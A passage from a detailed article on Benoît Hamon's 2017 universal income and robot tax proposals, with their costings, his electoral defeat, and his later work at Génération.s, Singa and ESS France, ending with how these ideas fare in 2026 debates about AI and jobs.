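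More people were in work in France in 2025 than in 2017, so the general shortage of work that Hamon forecast had not arrived. A 2025 Stanford study of American payroll records found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while a Danish study from the same year found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. By June 2026 Riché was reporting that competition from AI agents had made it much harder for American graduates to find work. Hamon's forecast looks stronger for young office workers than for the workforce as a whole.

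### The first universal income

In early 2017 the French minimum benefit for people of working age, the RSA, paid €536 a month to a single person with no other income, according to IPP (2017), a public policy research institute. Most people under 25 could not claim it, and many of those who could did not apply. Hamon proposed to start from the RSA and build a universal income in three stages. Institut Montaigne's *Analyse des propositions Benoît Hamon*, from a think tank with business backing, costed each one before any savings or new taxes:

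1. In 2017 the RSA would rise to €600 and go automatically to everyone entitled to it. Everyone aged 18 to 25 would also receive €600, whatever their income. This would cost up to €45 billion a year, most of it for the young.
2. The €600 would then go to every adult. For 51.6 million people, at €7,200 a year each, that comes to €372 billion.
3. The payment would eventually rise to €750 a month, or €9,000 a year. The bill would then be about €464 billion, or 21% of GDP.

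Hamon put the cost of the full scheme at €300 billion a year. He suggested paying for it by merging some benefits, taxing spouses separately, closing tax loopholes and fighting tax evasion. Institut Montaigne thought several of his figures were too high. For example, he expected €24 billion from separate taxation, while a 2011 official estimate was €5.5 billion. After allowing for possible savings and revenue, the institute put the remaining cost at between €305 billion and €424 billion, with a central figure of €349 billion.

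It was also unclear how universal the income would be. In January Hamon was still open to limiting the second stage to people with less than about €2,000 a month, which would have cut its cost to around €260 billion. The terms of the final goal were therefore still open when primary voters made their choice, although the first stage was fairly detailed.

Valls said that the scheme would ruin the public finances and that Hamon was making promises he could not keep. He also argued that the left should stand for work and decent wages, and that paying everyone without conditions amounted to giving up on the unemployed. The financial criticism was strong, since Hamon had no convincing way to raise €300 billion. But Valls was not entirely consistent. As prime minister he had taken up the idea of a basic income in September 2016, as LDH's *Faut-il mettre en place un revenu de base* (2017) notes,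 and he was now promising a "decent income" of about €800. His version would have merged existing benefits and kept a means test, so it was much cheaper and a much smaller change.

### The economists' appeal

On 25 January, the day of the last debate between Hamon and Valls, ten researchers published an appeal for a "credible and bold" universal income. They included Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez, both known for their work on inequality, the sociologist Dominique Méda, and the economists Antoine Bozio and Julia Cagé (La Vie des idées, 2017). In *For a credible and bold basic income*, an English version of the appeal, Piketty (2017) defended Hamon against the charge that his proposal showed he was unfit to govern. Piketty and Cagé soon joined Hamon's campaign.

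They also changed what he was proposing. Piketty saw little sense in paying €600 a month to someone earning €2,000 or €5,000 and then taking the same amount back in tax, according to a passage quoted in *Le Revenu d'existence, une réforme triple*. If the state subtracts the payment from the tax a person owes, most of the hundreds of billions never have to be collected and paid out. This answers part of Valls's objection, because the gross cost of a universal payment exaggerates the burden on taxpayers as a whole. But someone still has to pay for whatever poorer households gain.

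French campaigners for an unconditional income complained that Piketty had confused the public about what "basic income" meant, according to *France* (2017), from BIEN, their international counterpart. He was using the term for a payment that shrank as earnings rose and that better-paid people would not receive at all.

### The revision of March 2017

Hamon had largely adopted the economists' approach by March. The first step, planned for 2018, would now cover people on the RSA, young adults who filed their own tax return, and workers earning up to 1.9 times the minimum wage (SMIC). Pensioners would be included later. A conference with unions and employers would then plan the extension to everyone and the increase to €750, which remained the official goal. *Mon projet* compared this to how France had built its social security system over many years.

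Pierre Madec and Xavier Timbeau, economists at the OFCE, a research centre at Sciences Po, turned the announcement into a formula. For a single adult, Madec and Timbeau started from €600 a month and subtracted 27.4% of gross income. The SMIC was then €1,480 gross for a full-time job, which gives the following results:

| Monthly gross pay | €600 minus 27.4% of pay | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €600 | The full payment |
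| €740 (half the SMIC) | €397 | A partial payment |
| €1,480 (the SMIC) | €194 | A partial payment |
| €2,190 (about 1.5 SMIC) | €0 | No payment and no income tax |
| €2,664 (1.8 SMIC) | –€130 | Income tax of €130 |
| €2,812 (1.9 SMIC) | –€170 | Income tax of €170, about the same as before |

The scheme was therefore a tax cut for people earning more than about 1.5 times the SMIC. On the 2017 tax scale, a single person earning 1.8 times the SMIC paid roughly €160 a month in income tax and would have saved about €30 of that under the scheme. The gain disappeared at 1.9 times the SMIC, and the existing tax rules applied above that level.

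Recipients could gain less than the full payment, because the new income would have replaced both the RSA and the *prime d'activité*, a top-up for low-paid workers. Someone already receiving the full RSA of €536 would have been only €64 better off. Muet, a Socialist deputy who supported the scheme, wrote in *Le revenu universel, socle d'une refondation de la protection sociale* (2017) that a full-time worker on the SMIC would take home €1,350 instead of €1,150. That matches the formula but leaves out any top-up the worker was already getting. Muet estimated that 40% of those entitled to the top-up never claimed it. They and young adults who had no right to the RSA would have gained most from an automatic payment on the payslip.

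The formula can also be used to check Valls's point about the value of work. Under the revised scheme, a low-paid worker would have lost about 35 cents of the payment for each extra euro of take-home pay. Under the existing top-up, as IPP describes it, the loss was 38 cents, or 18 cents for people earning between 0.5 and 0.8 times the SMIC. For most low-paid workers, the reward for working more would have stayed much the same. It would have fallen for those in the 18-cent band and for those earning between 1.5 and 1.9 times the SMIC, whose gain shrank as their pay rose. These problems are fairly common in means-tested benefits and do not amount to paying people to stay at home.

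The cost fell to about a tenth of the original. Muet gave a net figure of €35 billion a year. Institut Montaigne's *Programme de Benoit Hamon* (2017) estimated €36 to €42 billion, which it described as consistent with the candidate's assumptions. Madec and Timbeau estimated €45 to €50 billion. They started from €51 billion for 11.6 million households, then subtracted about €15 billion for the two benefits it replaced and €6 billion by counting other benefits as income. To the remaining €30 billion or so, they added nearly €20 billion for young people who would leave their parents' tax return in order to claim. Most of the disagreement over cost concerned this group.

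Madec and Timbeau also estimated that the scheme would cut the poverty rate from 13.4% to 8.5%, raise the standard of living of the poorest tenth of households by 38% on average, and make France one of the most equal countries in the European Union. They assumed that nobody would work more or less as a result, and they left out the taxes needed to pay for the scheme. Hamon intended to use €10 billion from an existing tax credit for employers, which would have covered only part of the cost.

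BIEN's *Benoît Hamon dilutes basic income proposal* (2017) linked the change to his struggling campaign, which was fourth in the polls and losing Socialist support to Macron. That may explain the timing, but the revised plan was also better policy, since Hamon could say who would gain and roughly what it would cost. However, he still called it a "universal income", although most adults would not receive it at first. Opponents could still attack him over the €300 billion version, and supporters of a true universal income felt let down.

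### The robot tax

Hamon's other well-known proposal, a tax on the wealth created by machines that replace workers, was much less developed. As summarised in Renaissance Numérique's *Le programme numérique du Parti socialiste* (2017), he argued that most of this wealth goes to shareholders. The tax could take the form of social contributions, and the money would fund measures such as the universal income. A related proposal would have let works councils in companies with more than 2,000 employees veto major decisions, including plans to bring in robots.

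Hamon's proposal to tax robots responded to a real problem. Payroll contributions fund much of French social protection, and a firm that replaces an employee with a machine stops paying contributions for that job. In *Les enjeux d'une taxe sur les robots* (2019), the secretariat of the Conseil d'orientation des retraites, an official pensions council, later raised the same concern that automation could shrink the base for social contributions.

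By March the purpose of Hamon's proposed robot tax had changed. The "social contribution on robots" would go into a fund to create as many jobs as automation destroyed and to retrain workers for them. *Mon projet* mentioned only new jobs as a use for the money, although Institut Montaigne understood that part of it would still go to the universal income. Hamon never stated a rate, and Institut Montaigne left the tax out of its costing because he had not explained how to calculate it. The common description of his universal income as "funded by a robot tax" therefore greatly overstates the tax's role.

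The hardest part of designing a robot tax was deciding what to tax. A welding arm in a car factory is clearly a robot, but it is less clear whether a self-service till or accounting software is one. A tax based on the wages of workers replaced by machines would apply to a supermarket that dismissed its cashiers, but not to a new competitor that had never hired any. Hamon's phrase "wealth created by robots" suggested a broader levy on a firm's output or profits, which would not require counting machines. But a critic quoted by Mines Paris, an engineering school, pointed out that France already taxed profits and value added. On that view, Hamon was proposing to raise existing taxes under a new name.

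Business-minded critics feared that taxing robots would discourage investment. Fondation Concorde called the reasoning absurd, and *The Robot Tax* (Burleigh, 2017), published by a network of free-market think tanks, described the tax as a levy on innovation and growth. The critics had a reasonable point about French industry, which used fewer than half as many robots per worker as German industry, while Germany had much lower unemployment. If French factories were losing business because they had automated too little, a tax on robots could lead to job losses.

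In response, Hamon proposed to exempt any company whose workforce grew as it automated, and to spend the revenue from the tax on jobs and training. The exemption partly met the objection, since a manufacturer that bought robots, won orders and hired more people would pay nothing, but it did not help a firm that needed to cut staff to survive. Institut Montaigne noted that it also reduced revenue by excluding many of the companies Hamon wanted to tax. Left-wing deputies later specified a rate, 1% of the value each robot produced, in Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues' *Amendement n° I-2712* to the 2025 budget, but they withdrew the amendment before any debate.

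## The 2017 defeat, Génération.s and the move to non-profit work

In the days after Hamon won the primary, polls put him at about 16% for the presidential election. He was behind Marine Le Pen of the National Front, Macron and François Fillon, the candidate of the right, but well ahead of Mélenchon. Twelve weeks later he finished fifth with 6.36%, the worst result for a Socialist presidential candidate since 1969.

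### From 16% to 6%

Only the top two candidates in a French presidential election reach the run-off, and three candidates were competing for the votes to the left of Macron. Hamon spent most of February trying to reduce the number of left-wing candidates.

He succeeded with Yannick Jadot, the Green candidate, who withdrew on 23 February. In return, Hamon promised to phase out nuclear power within 25 years and to drop a planned airport at Notre-Dame-des-Landes, near Nantes. The PS also left around forty parliamentary constituencies to the Greens, whose members approved the pact by a large majority. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2017-165 PDR du 18 mars 2017* (2017) therefore listed no Green among the eleven candidates, for the first time since 1974. But Jadot had been polling at about 2%, so the pact could not have gained Hamon many votes even if every Green voter had followed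 it.

Mélenchon had far more votes to bring, and his terms were harder. He wanted Hamon to deny Socialist backing to outgoing ministers, such as El Khomri, who were standing for parliament. Hamon could hardly do that without splitting the party that was paying for his campaign. They also disagreed about Europe. Mélenchon was prepared to leave the EU treaties if other governments would not renegotiate them, while Hamon wanted to stay and give the eurozone its own parliament, an idea of Piketty's. Neither man would stand down for the other, and by the end of February both had said they would run separately.

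Meanwhile the right of the PS was moving to Macron. François de Rugy, who had lost to Hamon in the primary, endorsed Macron in February, and the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, did so on 23 March. Valls followed on 29 March. Like the other primary candidates, he had signed a promise to support the winner, but he said he would take no risks with Le Pen so strong. Montebourg replied that everyone now knew what Valls's signature was worth.

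The table gives rough averages of the published polls, in percentages, with the result in the last row.

| | Hamon | Mélenchon | The two together | Macron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 16 | 10 | 26 | 22 |
| Mid-March, before the first television debate | 13 | 12 | 25 | 25 |
| End of March, when Valls endorsed Macron | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Eve of the vote | 7 | 19 | 26 | 24 |
| Result, 23 April | 6.4 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 24.0 |

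Hamon received 2,291,288 votes in the official count. A slightly lower figure that also circulates, 2,268,838 votes or 6.35%, comes from the provisional returns. These appear, for instance, in Fondation Robert Schuman's *Emmanuel Macron affrontera Marine Le Pen au deuxième tour de l’élection présidentielle* (2017), published the day after the vote.

### Why the vote collapsed

Hamon's supporters mostly blamed his defeat on the desertions. His critics in the party blamed his programme, which they thought was too left-wing and too expensive, and many commentators pointed to tactical voting. All three contributed, but at different times.

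The desertions hurt Hamon, but Valls's came too late to explain most of his fall. Hamon had already lost about six of his sixteen points by the time Valls spoke, and the voters who left after that seem to have gone mainly to Mélenchon, whom Valls was unlikely to recommend. Valls and the others probably did more damage in February and March, when there was news every week of another Socialist refusing to campaign for the party's candidate.

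Hamon's programme better explains the votes he never had. About two million people voted in the primary run-off, while 36 million cast valid votes in April. An Ipsos survey found that nearly half of those who had voted for Hollande in 2012 chose Macron, about a quarter chose Mélenchon, and only around 15% chose Hamon. Many moderate Socialists had evidently left before the campaign began, and a former rebel proposing a €300 billion universal income was badly placed to win them back. But left-wing ideas as such did not put voters off, since Mélenchon almost doubled his support with a programme that was further to the left on most subjects. Hamon struggled because supporters of the government preferred Macron, while its left-wing opponents could vote for Mélenchon, who had never belonged to it.

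Tactical voting then turned a poor result into a disastrous one. In February it should have helped Hamon against Mélenchon, since he was the stronger of the two. The television debate of 20 March changed that. Mélenchon did well in it and was soon ahead, and from then on anyone who wanted a left-wing candidate in the run-off had a reason to leave Hamon. Other left-wing voters feared a choice between Fillon and Le Pen and turned to Macron. The combined share of Hamon and Mélenchon hardly moved for three months, which suggests that most of Hamon's loss was Mélenchon's gain. (Polls of this kind show only net changes. Hamon may have lost more voters to Macron than the totals suggest, while Mélenchon drew others from elsewhere.)

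Mélenchon missed the run-off by about 619,000 votes, so a little over a quarter of Hamon's voters could have put him there. Mélenchon's supporters held this against Hamon for years. Their complaint is understandable, but the same complaint applies to Mélenchon, who had refused to withdraw in February when Hamon was well ahead of him.

### The run-off and the lost seat

On the evening of 23 April Hamon accepted responsibility for the defeat and asked his voters to support Macron against Le Pen. He said Macron did not belong to the left, but distinguished between a political opponent and an enemy of the Republic. Mélenchon made no such appeal that night. In a poll on the day of the run-off, Harris (2017) found that 79% of Hamon's first-round voters had chosen Macron and 4% Le Pen, while 17% had abstained or cast a blank or spoilt ballot. Among Mélenchon's voters the figures were 53%, 11% and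 36%. Hamon's voters were probably closer to Macron to begin with, so his appeal explains only part of the difference.

The parliamentary elections came five weeks later. The PS dropped the universal income from its platform and fell from about 280 deputies to 30. In his constituency, Hamon took nearly 23% in the first round on 11 June and came third, less than a point behind the candidate of the right. A third-placed candidate can advance to the second round only with votes from at least 12.5% of registered voters. Fewer than half of them voted, so Hamon's share was too small. Nadia Haï, from Macron's party, won the seat.

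### Génération.s

On 1 July 2017 Hamon launched the 1 July Movement in Paris and announced that he was leaving the PS, though not socialism. He wanted local committees of left-wingers from any party to rebuild the left from below. He said 11,000 people had taken part in the movement's creation, and Jadot was among its prominent supporters. Régis Juanico, who had succeeded Hamon as head of the MJS and was now a deputy, also joined, giving the movement a seat in parliament. Laura Slimani, another former MJS president, joined in October. At its founding congress in Le Mans on 2 December, the movement became Génération.s.

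In January 2018 the party claimed 50,000 members. Nobody outside it checked the figure, and its later election results do not suggest an active membership of that size. It also had funding problems, because public funding for French parties depends largely on their votes in parliamentary elections, and Hamon had founded the party two weeks after one.

Hamon planned to unite the left in time for the European election of May 2019. At Le Mans he had announced an alliance with Yanis Varoufakis, the former Greek finance minister, whose movement DiEM25 wanted to run lists in several countries on a single programme. The resulting coalition, European Spring, gave Hamon a clear position on the EU, the issue that had divided him from Mélenchon. He wanted the left to change the EU from inside, through a party that crossed borders.

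The election used national lists and proportional representation, with a minimum of 5% to win any seats. Hamon's list took 741,772 votes, or 3.27%, which was about a third of his presidential vote and nearly 400,000 votes too few for a seat. His movement was meant to bring the left together, but it competed with four other left-wing lists of some size. Two of the lists that beat his were led by people who had supported the movement in 2017. Jadot took about 13.5% for the Greens, and the essayist Raphaël Glucksmann took about 6% for a list backed by the PS.

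The day after the election, Hamon said he would step back to think about his future and the party's. Génération.s survived as a small partner in larger left-wing coalitions, winning four seats in the National Assembly in 2022 and six in 2024. These coalitions were roughly the unity Hamon had called for, though others negotiated them.

In 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Hamon published *Ce qu'il faut de courage* ("The courage it takes"), a plea for a universal income. The timing was good, since the state had spent the spring paying most of the wages of more than eight million furloughed employees, and income support on a huge scale no longer looked unthinkable. But furlough was temporary and went only to people who had jobs, so it did not settle the old argument about a permanent payment to everyone.

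### Singa

Hamon left party politics in 2021 to run Singa, a non-profit network that helps refugees and other migrants build a life in their new country. Hamon (2024) wrote in a letter of 21 February 2024 that he had been running it for nearly three years, which puts his start in the spring of 2021. Some reference works still list him as a member of Génération.s, but when he was chosen to lead ESS France, its outgoing president said that he had taken a different path from active politics, and Riché describes him as retired from it. This evidence shows when he changed careers, but not when his party membership ended.

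Singa began in France in 2012. It tries to introduce the people it works with, whom it calls "newcomers", to local people as equals. Members meet through shared interests, such as cooking or sport, or through joint projects. Singa also runs incubators, which give newcomers and locals advice and contacts while they start a business or an association. According to a profile on MIT Solve, an American programme for social entrepreneurs, it had incubators in 18 cities and seven countries. Singa says half of the ventures it supported had created at least one job within six months, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway.

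He was director general of Singa Global, which links the national associations. In the 2024 letter he described a union with more than 130 staff and a community of over 80,000 members, and said that he had widened its sources of income and its lobbying of European governments. The letter was a job application, so it presents his record in its best light. He also tried out some of his ideas at Singa, introducing menstrual leave and an agreement on a four-day week. In 2017 he had wanted to shorten the working week for the whole country.

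Hamon still writes about the left. In *Une des qualités qui manque à la gauche aujourd’hui, c’est la joie*, Hamon (2026) argued that left-wing leaders could not beat the far right in a contest of anger and should defend culture, sport, leisure and "freed time". He cited a survey that Singa co-sponsored in late 2023, in which 61% of French people said they would leave their country if they faced the conditions migrants were fleeing. In his view, people can fear immigration and still put themselves in a migrant's place. *Le Monde* published the article in March 2026 and listed him as director general of Singa, so he had kept that post alongside his next one.

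### President of ESS France

The board of ESS France chose Hamon as its next president in a secret ballot among three candidates. ESS France (2024) announced the result on 10 April 2024. Hamon was to take over from Jérôme Saddier on 12 June, at a congress for the tenth anniversary of Hamon's social economy law.

In his application, Hamon acknowledged that a former minister and presidential candidate might be a handicap for an organisation that has to deal with every government. But he argued that political experience was useful when money was short, citing the €10 billion of spending the government had just cancelled, including €230 million for disability and dependent care and €180 million for asylum and the integration of foreigners. He asked for a multi-year law to set the state's goals and funding for the sector, and for a tax credit for social innovation. He also wanted more money for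 the regional chambers, which by one parliamentary estimate had a fiftieth of the resources of the chambers of commerce, and wanted public or non-profit bodies to provide care for small children and the very old.

Two years later he was mostly defending what the sector already had. In 2026 the government decided to withhold 30% of the social economy's budget for the rest of the year. ESS France said trust was "broken" (ASH, *Crédits de l'ESS sabrés*, 2026), and the government then gave way (ASH, *Crédits de l'ESS*). This was a small success, because the budget line for developing the sector is only about €19 million a year. At the end of July the sector's representatives abstained on the government's new national strategy for the social economy because they said it had too little funding (Carenews, *À Bercy, les acteurs de l’ESS affirment leur place*, 2026).

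The 2027 budget was a much bigger threat. The prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced about €54 billion of spending cuts, according to Carenews' *Budget 2027* (2026). ESS France's head of public affairs, Pauline Raufaste, explained its objections in Carenews' *Les acteurs de l’ESS se mobilisent contre un budget jugé insuffisant* (2026). The government proposed to cut €47 million from sport and €95 million from culture. It also proposed to shorten civic service, much of which young people do in associations, from eight months to six. The sector's own €19 million would stay the same. The greatest harm would probably be indirect, because local authorities, which fund many associations, would have to find €5.5 billion.

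Speaking in Paris in early November, Hamon said that he had no power to influence the 2027 finance bill, according to Mediatico's *L'ESS ne peut plus attendre l'alignement des planètes* (2026). ESS France was now concentrating on European funding. Negotiators were discussing an EU budget plan that would merge into one package regional funds, farm subsidies, border security and the European Social Fund, which pays for training and social inclusion. Hamon feared that governments would agree on the total first and then move money from social projects to borders. He urged France to join Spain and others in defending the Social Fund, and he also wanted social economy organisations to have access to the EU's competitiveness funding.

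He justified that second request by arguing that the social economy contributes to national and European economic sovereignty. He said its organisations are tied to a place, their jobs cannot move abroad, their capital does not leave, and nobody can buy them in Singapore or on the New York stock exchange. The argument has considerable merit, since an association has no shares to sell and a cooperative belongs to its members.

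The jobs are not necessarily safe, however. Mediatico's editorial *Pas rachetable, pas délocalisable* (2026) reported that the sector had lost 10,447 jobs in 2025 and that insolvency proceedings threatened about 6,300 more in a single quarter of 2026. A rural home-care service will never move to Asia, but its travel costs are high and public authorities often set its prices. If they do not raise those prices, the service can close. Hamon's argument is therefore stronger as a case for funding the sector than as a description of its resilience.

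Hamon also proposed a remedy that did not depend on any government. In June ESS France had launched a logo with the slogan "L'économie en mieux" (roughly, "a better economy"), and he wanted several thousand organisations to adopt it by the end of November. He told them to buy from one another when offers were equal, since they were always asking public authorities to buy from them on the same basis. With a presidential election due in 2027, he thought parties were taking the sector far more seriously than in 2022, and he called for the candidates to debate their plans for it.

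### The 2017 proposals in the age of AI

The idea of a universal income outlasted Hamon's campaign. In *Une proposition politiquement soutenable ?*, Sabaté writes that it suddenly entered mainstream French debate in 2017 and has never left it. Basic income campaigners, whom Hamon's revised plan had disappointed at the time, also reconciled with him. In *Benoît Hamon, invité spécial des prochains États généreux du revenu de base* (2024), the French movement for a basic income (MFRB) announced him as the special guest of its November 2024 meeting.

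By 2026 some of the best-known supporters of such ideas were running AI companies. In April Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a 13-page manifesto that floated a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on robots and higher taxes on capital gains. The first two closely resembled proposals in Hamon's programme. Altman also suggested a wealth fund, financed by the big AI companies, that would pay dividends to citizens.

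Riché asked Hamon about this for his *Le Monde* article of 6 June. Hamon said he was not surprised, because people in Silicon Valley had long been interested in the question. He credited them with recognising the "social catastrophe" that AI threatened, and said that some, including Altman, were looking for solutions that went to the root of the problem. But he thought that several of them saw themselves as demigods, and that a redistribution fund risked ending in a "privatisation of solidarity".

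The objection is that if companies decide how much to put into a fund and on what terms, people who have lost their jobs to AI depend on the goodwill of the firms that replaced them. When a parliament taxes companies and pays benefits instead, voters can change the rates and recipients have legal rights. Jean-Christophe Bélisle-Pipon, an ethicist whom Riché also interviewed, likewise asked who will decide on, finance and control such a system.

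Hamon's criticism does not apply to everything Altman proposed, since a robot tax or a capital gains tax would raise public money. A fund could also be public if the law required companies to contribute and an elected government ran it. The robot levy Hamon himself proposed in 2017 was meant to go into a fund.

Left-wing deputies have tried to write a robot tax into French law. In October 2024 they tabled two versions for the 2025 budget. The general version, from Lucas-Lundy and colleagues, capped its 1% levy at the minimum wage so as not to discourage investment. It left the government to define a robot by decree, with advice from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and so postponed the hardest question Hamon had faced. The second version, *Amendement n° I-2711* by Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi and colleagues, covered only automatic tills in food shops. Lucas-Lundy, Amirshahi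 and colleagues (2025) tabled a similar tax for the 2026 budget, in *Amendement n° I-2753*, as a first step towards a general one.

A self-service till is easy to recognise, so the narrower tax avoids the problem of definition. But the deputies did not say whether the "gross value" a till produces, to be taxed at 1%, meant its sales or the work it saved. If a till handled €500,000 of sales a year and saved the shop €25,000 in wages, the tax would be €5,000 on the sales or €250 on the wages saved. The deputies also did not say whether the ceiling was an hourly, monthly or annual minimum wage.

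The lead author, Benjamin Lucas-Lundy, belongs to Génération.s and is another former president of the MJS. Sophie Taillé-Polian, who also signed, is a leading member of the party. But the general amendment had 36 signatories and Génération.s had only six deputies, so at least thirty came from outside the party, many of them Greens or former allies of Mélenchon. The idea had spread well beyond Hamon's party, but the deputies withdrew all three amendments before any debate.
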